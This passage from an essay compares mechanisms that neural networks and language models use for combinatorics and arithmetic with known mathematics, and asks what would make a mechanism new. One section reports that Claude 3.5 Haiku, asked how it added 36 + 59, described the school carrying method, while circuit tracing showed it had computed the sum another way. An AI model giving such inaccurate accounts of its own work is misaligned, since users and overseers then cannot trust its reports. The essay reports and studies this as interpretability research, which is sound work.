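The levels of 110100 are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm starts from the peaks, which are the 1s followed by a 0. Here they are at positions 2 and 4, both on level 2. It writes the symbols at the peaks from right to left, which gives 11. Then it sends markers from each peak, to the right along a run of 0s and to the left along a run of 1s. From position 4 a marker goes to position 5, and from position 2 markers go to positions 3 and 1. The symbols there, from right to left, are 0, 0 and 1. In the next round the marker at 5 moves to 6, which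 adds a 0. The algorithm drops the other two markers, because the one at 3 would run into a 1 and the one at 1 would leave the string.

| Level | Positions, right to left | Symbols written |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 001 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

The output is 110010, as required. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026) proves that, apart from the reversal, the algorithm agrees with the zeta map for paths of every length. The proof compares the new algorithm level by level with one of the older algorithms, which uses the number of whole squares between the path and the diagonal in each row.

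The scaffolding map is less new than its markers suggest. Every 0 comes immediately after a position one level higher, and every 1 that isn't a peak comes immediately before such a position. The markers therefore cover exactly one level in each round. Sorting the symbols by level, from top to bottom, and reading each level from right to left gives the same output. The other older algorithm, the sweep map, also sorts a path's steps by level, although it reverses the string first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and say the main difference is the use of the peaks. By this classification's definition, the scaffolding map is still a new procedure as of 2025, but only if the description is detailed enough to include how the algorithm finds the next position.

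The proof shows that the algorithm is correct, but the evidence that the network runs it is weaker. When Huang and colleagues blocked all of the decoder's attention to 1s in the input, accuracy fell by only 1.5 per cent, so the decoder hardly needs attention to those positions to generate its output. A linear probe recovered the level from the encoder's activations with 84 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without a control probe, because levels are always odd at odd positions and even at even ones, so position alone rules out about half of them.

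The ablation also shows that the scaffolding map doesn't fully match the network. The map sends markers along the 1s and copies down what they find, but the network can work without reading the 1s. Since the 0s and their levels determine the rest of the path, the network could be filling in the missing symbols, but nobody has shown how. Huang and colleagues write that the network appears to use a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and that even small networks may learn different solutions depending on their random starts. The exact procedure is therefore partly the work of the people who cleaned it up. Calling what the network itself does a "new procedure" is a guess, because we know its mechanism only in outline.

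### Reflections in a triangular tiling

Grigsby and colleagues also proved a result after looking at attention patterns. They were studying a Coxeter group, which is a group generated by reflections. Its elements are all the movements of a plane produced by successive reflections in the lines of a tiling by equilateral triangles. If the reflections in the three sides of one triangle are called 1, 2 and 3, every element can be written as a word in these three letters, in infinitely many ways. Two rules convert one word for an element into another. A doubled letter, such as 11, cancels out, and 121 can be replaced by 212, and likewise for the other pairs of letters.

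The task was to predict which letters can come last, or first, in a shortest word for a given element. For example, the second rule turns 12132 into 21232 and then into 21323, so this element has shortest words that end in 2 and in 3. Neither rule applies to 12312, so a shortest word for that element can only end in 2.

Grigsby and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and about 800,000 weights on 1,998 words of up to 36 letters. Each word was in normal form, meaning the first in dictionary order among the shortest words for its element. When the network predicted last letters, attention from the final position favoured positions of the same parity (odd or even). This suggested the first proposition. In a shortest word with n letters, the last letter can of course come last. The second-to-last letter can also come last if and only if the same letter appears at positions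 i and i+2 for some i with the same parity as n. The remaining letter of the alphabet never can. In 12132, n is 5 and the 1s are at positions 1 and 3, so the 3 can come last even though the repetition is at the other end of the word.

The second proposition is that the first six letters of a normal form determine which letters can come first. For first letters, between 44 and 51 per cent of the attention from the final position went to the first six letters, compared with 17 per cent under an even spread. Grigsby and colleagues also trained the network on words with everything after the fifth letter hidden, and accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent. When they hid the first five letters instead, accuracy fell below 70 per cent on unseen data.

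Five letters are always enough. The answer depends on whether a letter in an odd position is repeated two places later. If the first such repetition came after the fifth letter, the rules could turn the word into one earlier in dictionary order, so it wouldn't be a normal form. The network's accuracy with five letters therefore matches the mathematics, and is slightly better than the proposition guarantees.

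Grigsby and colleagues proved both propositions without using the network, and the attention patterns recurred in all four of their training runs. However, attention patterns only show where a network gets its information. Researchers would need to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network looks for repeated letters and compares parities. Mathematicians have also known since 1993 how to do such tasks with a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a word letter by letter. Grigsby and colleagues leave the search for that algorithm in the network to future work.

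They think experts probably know both results, but they found no explicit reference for either. *On the affine Hecke category for SL₃* (2020) contains a closely related lemma about the same group. In that paper, a braid triplet is three consecutive letters of which the first and third are equal, and the distance between two braid triplets is the number of letters between their middle letters. According to the lemma, a word without doubled letters is as short as possible exactly when the distance between any two of its braid triplets is odd.

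The first proposition follows from the lemma. A letter can come last in a shortest word for an element exactly when adding it to the end of a shortest word for that element gives a word that can be shortened. Adding another copy of the second-to-last letter creates a braid triplet whose middle letter is at position n. By the lemma, the longer word can then be shortened exactly when some earlier triplet is at an even distance from the new one, which is the parity condition in the proposition. Adding the letter that differs from the last two creates no new triplet, so that letter can't come last.

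The parity rule is therefore neither new nor standard, like the Pizza algorithm today. A few specialists have used the main lemma behind it for years. *Combinatorial invariance conjecture for Ã₂* (2021) and *Shape and class of Bruhat Intervals* (2025) both restate it.

### Searching an incomplete record

A careful search can easily miss such a lemma. The title of its source refers to a Hecke category, an advanced algebraic structure, and the lemma itself is about words that can't be shortened. Grigsby and colleagues were asking which letters can come first or last, which mathematicians call the descent set. Someone who searched for results on descent sets would have had to recognise that a statement about braid triplets answered the same question. The Pizza algorithm is similarly hard to find, because a search for ways to add numbers is unlikely to lead to a textbook on averaging wind directions.

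The literature is also incomplete because mathematicians don't publish everything they know. A result may be too easy for a paper, or everyone in a small field may have worked it out once. Asking experts helps, but an expert who says a result is probably known hasn't supplied a proof or a date. Unpublished knowledge doesn't count in a classification that compares each mechanism with the literature, but it matters to anyone asking whether a network has gone beyond what people understand.

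The evidence for novelty is strongest for the scaffolding map. Its discoverers work in the field, described both older algorithms, compared theirs with the closer one, and claimed novelty only to the best of their knowledge. Another group with expertise in the subject, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), also calls the scaffolding map a new algorithm for the zeta map in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*. This is only a sentence in a survey of related work, not the result of a separate search.

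Cainelli and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. They collected 29 open problems about Dyck paths and similar objects to test AI systems, and needed to be sure that nobody had solved them. They searched the literature by hand and consulted experts, but could still say only that they knew of no solutions. Solutions to two of the problems appeared while they were preparing the paper.

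A single earlier paper can show that a procedure isn't new, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that it is. Deciding how closely the earlier paper must match takes judgement. The 2020 lemma on braid triplets doesn't mention descent sets, yet a specialist who needed the parity rule could have derived it from the lemma in minutes. Requiring an exact match would let an old result count as new after a change of notation, but if everything that follows from published results counted as known, no theorem would ever be new. A useful label therefore includes who searched, where and when, and the closest earlier work they found. For the scaffolding map this is the sweep map, and for the parity rule it is the 2020 lemma.

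## Arithmetic and counting in language models

The small networks in the previous sections each learned from examples of a single task, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human text, including price lists, timetables and explanations of how to carry the one. Since some of this text shows how people do arithmetic, we might expect language models to use familiar methods more often than the small networks do.

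The school method of adding in columns is hard for a language model to copy. The model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. Many models have a separate token for each number up to some limit, so 36 arrives as one symbol, with no separate 3 and 6 to put in columns. A model that answers a sum immediately must also finish the calculation in one pass through its layers, without writing anything down.

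### Waves that come from text

The finding that language models add with Fourier waves goes back to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The paper mainly studies GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, after extra training on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right.

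Each layer of such a model contains an attention part and a set of neurons, and both add their output to a running total of activations that later layers take as input. Zhou and colleagues converted each part's output into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some parts raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder after division by a small number, as when the neurons in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers. Waves with long periods change slowly along the number line, so they identify numbers near the answer. The right remainders come from waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

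Removing one kind of wave at a time produced the errors that this account predicts. Without the slow waves in the neurons' output, accuracy fell to 35.9 per cent. The wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so their last digit was still right. Without the fast waves in the attention output, accuracy fell to 78.4 per cent, and the errors were smaller than 6.

The waves came from the model's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on sums alone, it developed no fast waves and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54 per cent when trained from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs when it started with fixed number embeddings from a model already trained on ordinary text.

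The convolution argument left open why waves appear in ordinary addition, where nothing wraps around. Decimal notation helps explain this, because last digits repeat every ten numbers and the models picked up that pattern from text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found similar waves in how numbers are embedded in transformers, in language models with other designs and even in classical word embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated from which words appear near each other and which never do arithmetic. But only some of these systems cleanly encoded remainders. Waves in an embedding are therefore weak evidence that a model uses them to add.

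### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the encoding and a procedure that uses it. They tested three models, without any extra training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

According to their formula, the activations at the token for a number a are approximately

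h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine values, which are a itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The matrix C, fitted to the model, turns these values into a full list of activations. A point that moves steadily forward while it goes round a circle traces a helix. Here the four periods give four circles, which share one forward direction.

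Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on every circle, as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |
| Straight line | 36 | 59 | 95 | About 95 |

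All four periods divide 100, so the circles alone can't distinguish 95 from 195. The straight part of the helix has to do that.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activations at that number with the helix formula's values for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the right number's real activations and 6.13 for the best general-purpose summary with nine values, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula didn't work just because it had many adjustable parameters.

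The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks: dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. So the models' encoding of numbers probably contains more than the helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out the procedure in most detail for GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn these helices into one for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers. Formulas based on the helix reproduced the inputs to the most important neurons well enough to preserve about 75 per cent of their performance.

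The step between the helices is unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that computation. They call the procedure the Clock algorithm, although the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in this same step. Their evidence for the helices before and after the step is stronger than their evidence for any particular way of getting from one to the other.

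*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months. A model could instead place the months on a circle with twelve positions, as a small network trained only on months might.

### One sum by two paths

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The Anthropic researchers used a technique from *Circuit Tracing* to build a replacement model, which imitates the original model's neurons with 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. The researchers could then trace how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

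The calculation ran along two paths at once. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 led to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for the last digits led to a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the rough path adds whole numbers instead of their tens digits. Slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL divide the work in a similar way.

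When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. As far as the tracing shows, the model had not used the human method it described. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this happened because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate.

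The features for last digits also work outside arithmetic exercises. The one for 6 plus 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

The example is among the roughly one quarter of tried prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight. The replacement model reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it cannot explain them. The tracing also doesn't show how the rough path produces "near 92".

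### Counting to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2025) studies another task with numbers, predicting where a line of limited width ends. Much of the text that models are trained on, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines like this. To predict the line break, a model has to work out whether the next word will fit. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, a space and "tin" bring it to 46, but a space and "aluminum" bring it to 51. A person can see how much room is left, but a model receives only a list of tokens of different lengths.

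Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that, by the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the lines correctly with high probability. Near the start of the network, a linear probe predicted the number of characters so far and explained 98.5 per cent of its variance. However, the average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions hold 95 per cent of its variation. The curve is a compromise between giving every count its own direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would make them too hard to distinguish.

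Together, ten features cover the curve. One is active when the character count is about 35 to 55, another when it is about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

The model represents the line width on a similar curve. An attention head compares the two by, in effect, rotating one curve and checking how well the current count lines up with the width. The match is best when the line is a certain number of characters short of its limit, much as a typewriter bell rings shortly before the margin. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of the space left. The model encodes this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

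The experiments support the first part of this account well. Removing the six dimensions greatly raised the loss only where the next token was a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encodes 42 characters with the average for other counts, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

The curve looks like a helix in its three main dimensions, but calling it one can overstate the resemblance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to the count curve of another language model, and the helix explained only 18 per cent of the variance for counts from 20 to 300. A version of the model trained to match the ideal helix fitted it better than a version trained directly on line breaking (34 per cent of the variance against 19), but was less accurate, with an error of 7.3 characters against 4.6.

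### Many narrow rules

All these accounts describe a plan with a few steps. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found no such plan in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that separate neurons carry out.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to answer arithmetic problems correctly. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each relevant neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, either directly or through later neurons, and these increases add up.

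Nikankin and colleagues listed patterns that they could recognise and wrote a program to match neurons to them. For each of the four basic operations, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one pattern. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which the pattern applies, and by less on other problems. Neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero.

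The rules also helped to explain the model's mistakes. On problems it got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total than on problems it got right, even though there were more of these neurons on average. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the model to fail where too few rules applied.

Nikankin and colleagues' study and the helix study both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but only the helix study describes the models as using an algorithm. The two descriptions overlap more than the titles suggest. A neuron that responds to only part of the helix's period-10 circle acts as a rule about last digits, and a neuron that responds to the helix's long-period components acts as a rule about size. Nikankin and colleagues accept Fourier features as part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

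The helix and rule-based accounts differ on whether the model computes a shared intermediate result. In the helix account, the middle layers compute a + b once and the later neurons all use it, whereas a bag of independent rules needs no such result. Replacing GPT-J's activations at the last token with values from the formula for the helix of a + b worked well, which favours a shared result. But the rule-based account also covers subtraction, multiplication and division, and the helix describes some of those tasks less well. GPT-J may have something close to an algorithm for addition and a looser collection of rules for the other operations.

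### Classes for four mechanisms

| Mechanism | Models | Class | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition on a helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Specialist method | The step that combines the helices is unknown |
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Everyday method | People seldom add this way |
| Line-length counting on curves | Claude 3.5 Haiku | New procedure as of 2025 | A coarser description makes it an everyday method |
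| Many narrow rules | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Specialist method for the voting, no class for the whole | A better description might shorten the list |

The helix and the slow and fast waves of GPT-2-XL are specialist methods for the same reason as the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on, so the encoding is partly familiar, but people don't store digits as sines and cosines. This classification is provisional because it applies to a mechanism, and the central step of this one hasn't been identified.

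Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit. This is an unusual way to add, but people use the same method on multiple-choice tests. Someone who has to pick the value of 36 + 59 from 85, 92, 95 and 105 can reason that it is a bit over 90 and ends in 5. A language model is always in a similar position, because it scores every token it could write next.

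Described coarsely, a language model breaks lines by an everyday method. It counts the characters, subtracts the count from the line width and compares the result with the length of the next word. A finer description includes curves and attention heads that rotate them, and this has no obvious counterpart in what people do. Its parts are familiar from geometry and neuroscience, and it most closely resembles place cells and the way the Clock algorithm compares angles. It is reasonable to call the combination a new procedure, but only tentatively. The idea that networks track line length is not new, since Barez and colleagues mention work from 2015 and 2016 on neurons that did so in recurrent networks.

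The narrow rules are the hardest to classify. Anyone can understand a single rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180". Combining many weak rules by vote is standard in statistics, so the voting scheme is a specialist method. But to predict which sums the model will get wrong, we also need the rules and their weights, and nobody has a short statement of those. A lookup table for clock addition is also long, but "look it up" describes it adequately because the task determines every entry.

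The collection of rules as a whole fits none of the five classes. It is not a new procedure, because a new procedure must have a short statement and the collection has none so far. To count as a new concept, a missing concept would have to make a short statement possible, and nothing indicates that one would. The rules are also so plain that they give no reason to suspect an alien concept. The five classes leave out mechanisms that are long but conceptually simple, and whether people can understand a list this long is a separate question. The helix is the best candidate for shortening the list, since many rules about size and remainders could be read off a single curve.

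### Older models and current ones

None of these models is recent. GPT-J dates from 2021, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku is about two years old. The waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 are the finding most likely to hold for current models, because they appear in very different systems and reflect decimal notation.

The steps of the calculation are less certain to carry over from one model to another. Gemma-2-9B, for example, has a separate token for every digit, so it needs extra steps to combine digits into numbers. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might not use a bag of rules, since the methods people learn at school work on separate digits. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the two older models, perhaps because Llama3.1-8B has a different type of neuron.

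The evidence on counting is also mixed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features that respond to particular positions in a line, but reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which covers Llama3.1-8B and other open models, disagrees with part of Anthropic's account. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic as an open problem.

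The studies above examined sums that a model answers at once, but many current models write out their reasoning first. A model that writes out a column addition digit by digit follows an everyday method in its text. The network still has to calculate each digit internally, and it could do so using waves, memorised digit facts or a bag of rules.

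## What would make a mechanism new to mathematics

In a literal sense, known mathematics already describes every neural network, including the many narrow rules in Llama3-8B. A network multiplies its input by matrices, adds up the results and applies a few simple functions, such as the cut-off at zero. A list of the weights and the order of the operations describes the network completely.

A description that lists a network's weights is long. In the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding, the weights into and out of the neurons, and the last set of weights total 160,000 numbers, or about 5 million bits at 32 bits each. Calling a mechanism new to mathematics is therefore useful only if it means that the mechanism has no short description in existing concepts.

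Claims that a mechanism is familiar can be just as empty. To show that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers choose an alignment, which specifies where in the network each intermediate result is and how to convert activations into it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a suitable alignment always exists if the conversion can be arbitrarily complicated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that, under mild conditions, every network would then implement every algorithm. A complicated enough conversion does the computing itself, so the length of the description should include the length of the conversion.

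Mathematicians have a similar problem. The open problems that Cainelli and colleagues collected require a rule that assigns a numerical value to each path, so that the right number of paths get each value. Assigning the values arbitrarily meets this requirement but explains nothing. The experts they consulted could tell a natural rule from an arbitrary one by reading it, but had no formal criterion for the difference.

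### Novelty in bits

The full addition table for p = 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 values and needs about 6.8 bits, so the table needs about 87,000 bits. The expression (a+b)%113, where % gives the remainder, produces the same table from nine characters, or 72 bits. But the expression is only that short for a reader who already knows addition and remainders.

Describing the mechanism takes more text than the expression, which describes only the function. A paragraph of 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, is enough to state the Clock algorithm, and specifying which five of the 56 frequencies the network uses adds 22 bits. The paragraph doesn't reproduce every weight, so comparing the lengths of descriptions also requires agreeing on how accurate they must be.

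Let L(m | K) be the length of the shortest account of a mechanism m, at the agreed accuracy, for a reader who knows the concepts in a library K, and let L(m | K + c) be the length if the reader also learns a concept c. For specialist methods and new procedures, L(m | K) is already small. If a mechanism depends on a new concept c, we might expect L(m | K) to be large and L(m | K + c) to be small.

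However, an account can begin by defining c. Apart from a few linking symbols, this means that

L(m | K) ≤ L(c | K) + L(m | K + c)

A concept can shorten the description of a single mechanism by at most the length of the concept's own definition. Every concept that a network uses can be defined in existing terms, even if that definition is just the weights that compute it. If a short definition exists, the mechanism had a short description all along. So when we say that a mechanism has no short description without a concept, we must mean that every short description contains the concept's definition or something equivalent.

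A concept saves more when it is used repeatedly. *Direct cognition problem* (2026) gives the exact saving for one formal code. If an expression of b symbols occurs r times, naming it saves (r − 1)(b − 1) − 2 symbols. Naming a ten-symbol expression adds two symbols if the expression occurs once, but saves seven if it occurs twice and 169 if it occurs 20 times.

The savings grow much faster when definitions build on other definitions. Place notation, an example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), shortens 113 from 113 tally marks to three digits. *Compression is all you need* (2026) measured the effect in MathLib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof-checking program Lean. Entries stay about the same length however many layers of definitions they rest on. But replacing every concept with its definition until only basic terms remained would expand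 the longest entry to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. A reader without the library's definitions would conclude that much of modern mathematics has no short description.

### Why nobody can prove that a short description is missing

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a file as the length of the shortest program that can reconstruct it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, according to the invariance theorem in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012). The constant is roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. It hardly matters when comparing 87,000 bits with 72, but it can easily outweigh a difference of a few hundred bits.

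No program can compute this length for every file. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short proof based on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that takes more than a hundred words to define", which itself defines the number in far fewer words. Suppose a program could compute the length of any number's shortest description. With a few more lines, it could try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first number whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. The whole program might be 10,000 bits long, but because it produces that number, it is a description of the number far shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the program can't exist.

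Researchers can prove that a mechanism has a short description by writing one down, but there is no general way to prove that it has none. A claim of novelty therefore rests on a failed search, and anyone who finds a short description can refute it. Researchers could in principle try every program up to some length and running time, but there are about 2⁷³ programs of 72 bits or fewer, and far more that are as long as a paragraph.

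A failed search is also poor evidence that a concept is missing, because most tables have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible 113-by-113 tables of numbers from 0 to 112 has a description even 1,000 bits shorter than the table itself. The narrow rules in Llama3-8B may lack a short description because nobody has thought of the right concept, or because the rules have little in common. To support the claim that a mechanism uses a new concept, researchers have to state the concept and show that it shortens the description.

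### When two procedures are the same

A procedure is new only if it differs from existing ones, but there is no agreed definition of when two procedures are the same. In 2001 the logician Richard Shore asked for a definition that would distinguish programs that express the same algorithm in different languages from programs that produce the same outputs using different algorithms. In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no precise definition can do this.

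One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. For 48 and 18, the usual version divides repeatedly, leaving remainders of 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is the last nonzero remainder, 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which turns (48, 18) into (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and finally (6, 6). The second version takes more steps, but a child who can't divide could use it. Most mathematicians still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

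For Blass and colleagues, whether two algorithms are the same depends mainly on the purpose of the comparison. Someone running a program on a small device may care about differences in memory use that don't matter to someone using the algorithm in a proof. Likewise, the Clock and Pizza algorithms in neural networks are different for someone who wants to predict a network's errors, but a teacher explaining how waves can add numbers might treat them as one. Personal interest can also affect the judgment, since an algorithm's inventor is more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the two versions are the same.

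Even when two algorithms have the same purpose, there is no clear boundary between them. To put 48 exam papers in alphabetical order, Blass would make 16 piles of three, sort each pile by inserting the papers one at a time, and then merge the piles in pairs. With piles of one paper, this is the standard algorithm mergesort, and with a single pile of 48, it is another standard algorithm, insertion sort. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

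Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, proposes a measure of distance instead of a yes-or-no answer. He links two programs by a chain of rewriting rules, none of which ever changes what any program computes. The distance is the length of the most complicated rule in the best chain. Renaming variables takes only a simple rule, so the renamed program is close to the original. But because only the most complicated rule counts, the programs at either end of a chain of small changes like Blass's are also close. Doubrovinski also proves that for any function with infinitely many inputs, nobody could approximate all these distances, even with a device that could tell which programs eventually stop.

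### Strange programs for familiar numbers

A difficult test case is the system in *Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023), which writes programs for the sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The system starts from random programs in a small language with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, basic arithmetic, a conditional and a few kinds of loop, and it never sees a program written by a person. After each round, it keeps the shortest and the fastest program for each sequence and trains a network on them, and the network then generates new ones. The longest run found programs for more than 78,000 sequences in 190 rounds. The programs are outputs, so they don't show the network's own mechanism. But their steps are all explicit, so we can try to classify them without first having to reconstruct them from weights and activations.

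The system found 24 programs for the prime numbers. To test a number n, one of them starts with the value n − 2 and goes through each d from 2 to n − 1. At each d it subtracts 1, unless the current value is a multiple of d. The number is prime if the final value is 0. For 5 the values are 3, 2, 1 and 0. For 6 they are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with no subtraction at d = 2 because 4 is a multiple of 2.

The program is an unusual form of trial division, the schoolbook method of trying one divisor after another. It looks mysterious because it never checks whether d divides n. Until the first pause, however, the value on reaching d is n − d, which is a multiple of d exactly when n is. The countdown therefore pauses at the smallest divisor and can't make up the lost step.

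Two other programs are strange for a different reason. They are familiar definitions of a sequence slightly different from the primes. For odd n, they check whether 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 is a multiple of n, as it is for every odd prime. This standard test goes back to Pierre de Fermat, but some composite numbers also pass it, the first being 341, or 11 × 31. The programs were accepted because the encyclopedia's list of primes ends before 341.

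The system also reinvented a useful technique that mathematicians have long known, called a pairing function. Its language allows only two variables at a time, so it learned to pack two numbers a and b, with a at least as large as b, into the single number a(a + 1)/2 + b. For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes 7. Several of its programs use this technique, including one that adds up the fifth powers of a number's divisors.

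These programs offer some support for preferring short descriptions. Gauthier and colleagues checked them on 100 further terms of their sequences. Among the programs that finished in time, 90.57 per cent of the shortest were still correct, compared with 77.51 per cent of the fastest. Letting the system define names for pieces of code and reuse them had no clear benefit, perhaps because writing everything out in full is less of a burden for a machine than for people. A concept that people need in order to follow a mechanism may therefore make little difference to the network.

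### Four tests

Four tests together can help to separate specialist methods, new procedures and new concepts.

| Test | Specialist method | New procedure | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search by specialists | Finds the procedure | Finds the parts but not the combination | Doesn't find a central part |
| Step-by-step translation | Leads to a published procedure | Leads to a new sequence of known steps | Works only by writing out the new definition |
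| Shortening of other descriptions | The library already includes the saving | Small saving, mostly on similar tasks | Large saving on many tasks |
| Use outside the network | Already common | Possible on related problems | Possible on apparently unrelated problems |

The Clock algorithm can serve as the known case. For the invented case, suppose a network learns to tell whether one knotted loop of string can be turned into another without cutting the string. It does this by computing a number for each loop, which researchers call the loop's slack. Defining slack in existing mathematics takes 2,000 symbols.

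A team can quickly classify the Clock algorithm through a literature search if someone on the team knows signal processing and searches for "convolution" instead of "clocks". Even if specialists in knots find no mention of slack, it may be known under another name.

Translating the mechanism into published mathematics is a more demanding test. In the strict version that *Parasite Features* (2026) describes, interchange interventions on the network and on the proposed algorithm must give the same outputs for every pair of inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses that the answer always depends on the chosen alignment, so the conversion should be short. One line converts the Clock algorithm's sines and cosines into the terms of a textbook convolution. Slack would fail the test if two loops had different slack but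 agreed on all the standard numbers that mathematicians compute for knots, because no rule could then recover slack from those numbers. A translation into some other published idea might still exist.

The formula for savings suggests how to test whether a name shortens the account of a network. Naming slack makes the account two symbols longer if slack occurs once, but 57,969 symbols shorter if it occurs in 30 places. The case for a new concept would be much stronger if the name also shortened the accounts of networks with other tasks. Fourier waves pass this test easily, since they appear in accounts of both the Clock algorithm and GPT-2-XL, but they are already in the library. Among the real mechanisms, approximate cosets come closest to a new concept, because one definition covers several of these mechanisms. But the definition is a short combination of standard parts and has so far been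 useful mainly for modular addition, so it fits better under "new procedure".

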